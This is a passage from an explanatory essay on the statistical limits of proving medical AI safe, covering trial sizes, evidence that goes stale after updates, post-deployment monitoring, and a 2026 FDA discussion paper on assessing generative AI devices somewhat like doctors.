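It is easier to show that a new process is safe enough in medicine than in aviation, because the present failure rate is much higher. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. If doctors working alone misdiagnose several patients in every hundred, a hospital can aim to show that its new process is no worse than the old one, as MASAI did for breast cancer screening. It does not have to show that the process fails less than once in a billion cases.

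Such a comparison still needs many cases if errors are uncommon. Suppose clinicians make an error in 10% of cases, and a trial has to show that a device's error rate is no higher than 12%. If their true error rates are equal, the trial needs about 3,500 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of succeeding. For a dangerous error that clinicians make in 1 case in 1,000, the trial needs about 16,000 cases in each group to show that the device makes it less than twice as often as they do.

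### Evidence that goes out of date

A test result applies to the system that engineers tested, used the way they tested it. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one setting from tests in another.

In a combined process, the model, the patients and the doctors can all change. Many medical products rely on another company's language model, which that company can update for reasons unrelated to medicine. An update may correct one fault and introduce a worse one. On the strictest view, a hospital must then restart its count of cases without a failure. If the hospital handles 1,000 cases a day and the model changes every three months, it can record at most about 90,000 such cases per version. However good the model is, the hospital could not show a failure rate below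 1 in 30,000.

A small change to a well-tested product often leaves some of the earlier safety evidence relevant, but it is hard to tell whether a change is small. An engineer who thickens a bridge's supports can be fairly sure that the bridge will not become weaker. Software has no comparable margin of safety, and a minor alteration can greatly change how it handles a few unusual inputs.

The mix of patients can change even if nobody updates the model. A hospital that tested a model in summer will use it on more patients with influenza in winter, and a model tested at a specialist centre will be used on more healthy people once family doctors adopt it. Even if the model is just as good at recognising a disease, a smaller share of its warnings will be correct when the disease is rarer.

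Doctors' habits change too. The radiologists, for example, came to reject far fewer of the AI's warnings about blood clots. In its first months, a trial measures how doctors perform while they are still getting to know the tool. If they later check its answers less carefully, the combined process may become more dangerous even though the software hasn't changed.

### What monitoring can detect

Since old evidence loses value, a hospital has to keep collecting evidence after it starts using a system. It can rerun the AI on a stored set of cases with known answers. This quickly reveals a harmful update, but not a change in patients or doctors. To detect such changes, the hospital can have independent clinicians review a random sample of current cases. It can also track how often the AI raises a warning and how often doctors override it. These figures are easy to collect because nobody needs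 to know the right answers, but if warnings suddenly double, the hospital can't tell from the count alone whether the AI has become worse or the patients sicker.

Reviewing a sample works well for common errors. Suppose a process makes errors in 2% of cases, and a hospital reviews 500 cases a month. The hospital expects to find about ten errors and investigates if it finds 17 or more. Chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in 40 months. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the hospital has nearly a four-in-five chance of noticing in the first month.

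The same sample is almost useless for rare errors. If a dangerous error occurs once in 10,000 cases, the reviewers will see one about every 20 months. If the rate doubles, they will see one about every ten months, and the hospital would need years to detect the increase. It would help to review only the riskiest cases, if the hospital can identify them, or to combine results from many hospitals that use the same software.

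Monitoring also detects harm only after it has begun. If a hospital with 1,000 cases a day took a month to notice that its error rate had risen from 2% to 4%, it would make about 600 additional errors in that time. The delay is much longer for some outcomes. MASAI needed two years of follow-up after screening to count the interval cancers, and a hospital that relied on the same measure might have replaced its software before learning that the old version was missing tumours.

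### A proposal to assess AI somewhat like a doctor

Doctors can treat patients without being tested on every situation they might meet. They pass examinations, work under supervision and are then checked again during their careers. On 18 August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper that considers a similar approach to devices based on generative AI. Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, who disagree about whether AI should decide alone, helped write one of the proposals the paper cites, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get such devices approved.

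The paper grades a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though the device only gives information. The risk may also be greater when patients use a device by themselves, because they are less able to recognise its mistakes.

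Developers would first test the device on sets of cases, which the FDA calls benchmarking. These tests would cover medical knowledge and whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its intended role, signals uncertainty and gives consistent answers to rephrased questions. A device would score lower if it sent every patient to the emergency department. The FDA wants developers to test the finished product that doctors or patients will use, not just the language model inside it.

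They would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, with stricter methods for riskier devices. These methods range from using past patients' records to running a prospective trial, and include "shadow deployment", in which the device runs alongside normal care but nobody treating the patients sees its answers (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

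Shadow deployment could supply the data that Peng's theorem requires. The doctor and the AI would answer the same cases without influencing each other, so once the outcomes were known, a hospital could see who tends to be right when they disagree. This method would not show how doctors respond to the AI's advice. In trials, many doctors have rejected good advice or accepted bad advice, so a device meant to assist doctors also needs a test in which they use it.

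The FDA has not settled how good a device must be. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes a suggestion that developers might compare a device with a panel's consensus or with "a median clinician in practice". About half of all clinicians are better than the median, so a device that only matched the median would be better for patients who now see a worse clinician or none, but worse for the others. A panel's consensus is a higher standard for difficult cases, but it measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong.

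Passing an examination also shows less about an AI than about a doctor. We can reasonably assume that a doctor who passes has ordinary human abilities that nobody tested, but an AI can answer difficult questions and then fail in a way that no examiner thought to check. An AI may also change after passing, when the company behind the underlying model updates it. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such updates, and which changes should need its permission in advance. A manufacturer could agree with the FDA before approval on which changes it may make later and how it will test them.

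The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The paper suggests repeating the original tests, having clinicians review samples of real cases, and watching for a decline in performance. Innolitics strongly supports this exchange, partly because large studies before approval can bankrupt a company. It is an interested party, but it is right that a trial of one version cannot reveal problems that appear later.

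The exchange makes sense for errors that are fairly common, are discovered quickly and do little lasting damage. It is much harder to justify for rare or delayed harm, because monitoring is weakest there. Utah's prescription pilot in effect tests this approach, since doctors check fewer renewals as the system's record grows. Even if none of its first 1,250 patients were harmed, the true rate of harm could still be about 1 in 400 when doctors began to review only a small sample.

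Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will go through with it. The agency has said before that evidence collected after approval could settle remaining questions about a device, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept promises of such evidence. She also expects difficulty with sample sizes, and notes that the paper does not explain how developers should set the targets that a device has to meet. The FDA asks for advice on sample sizes and on whether software could do some of the monitoring. It suggests that a language model might mark a device's answers if the model is suitably independent. Because models often make the same mistakes, people would still need to check a sample of the marks.

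The paper changes no rules. The FDA's page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is not even draft guidance and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The agency is accepting comments until 19 October 2026. It published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) therefore warns that formal policy on generative AI could also take months or years.
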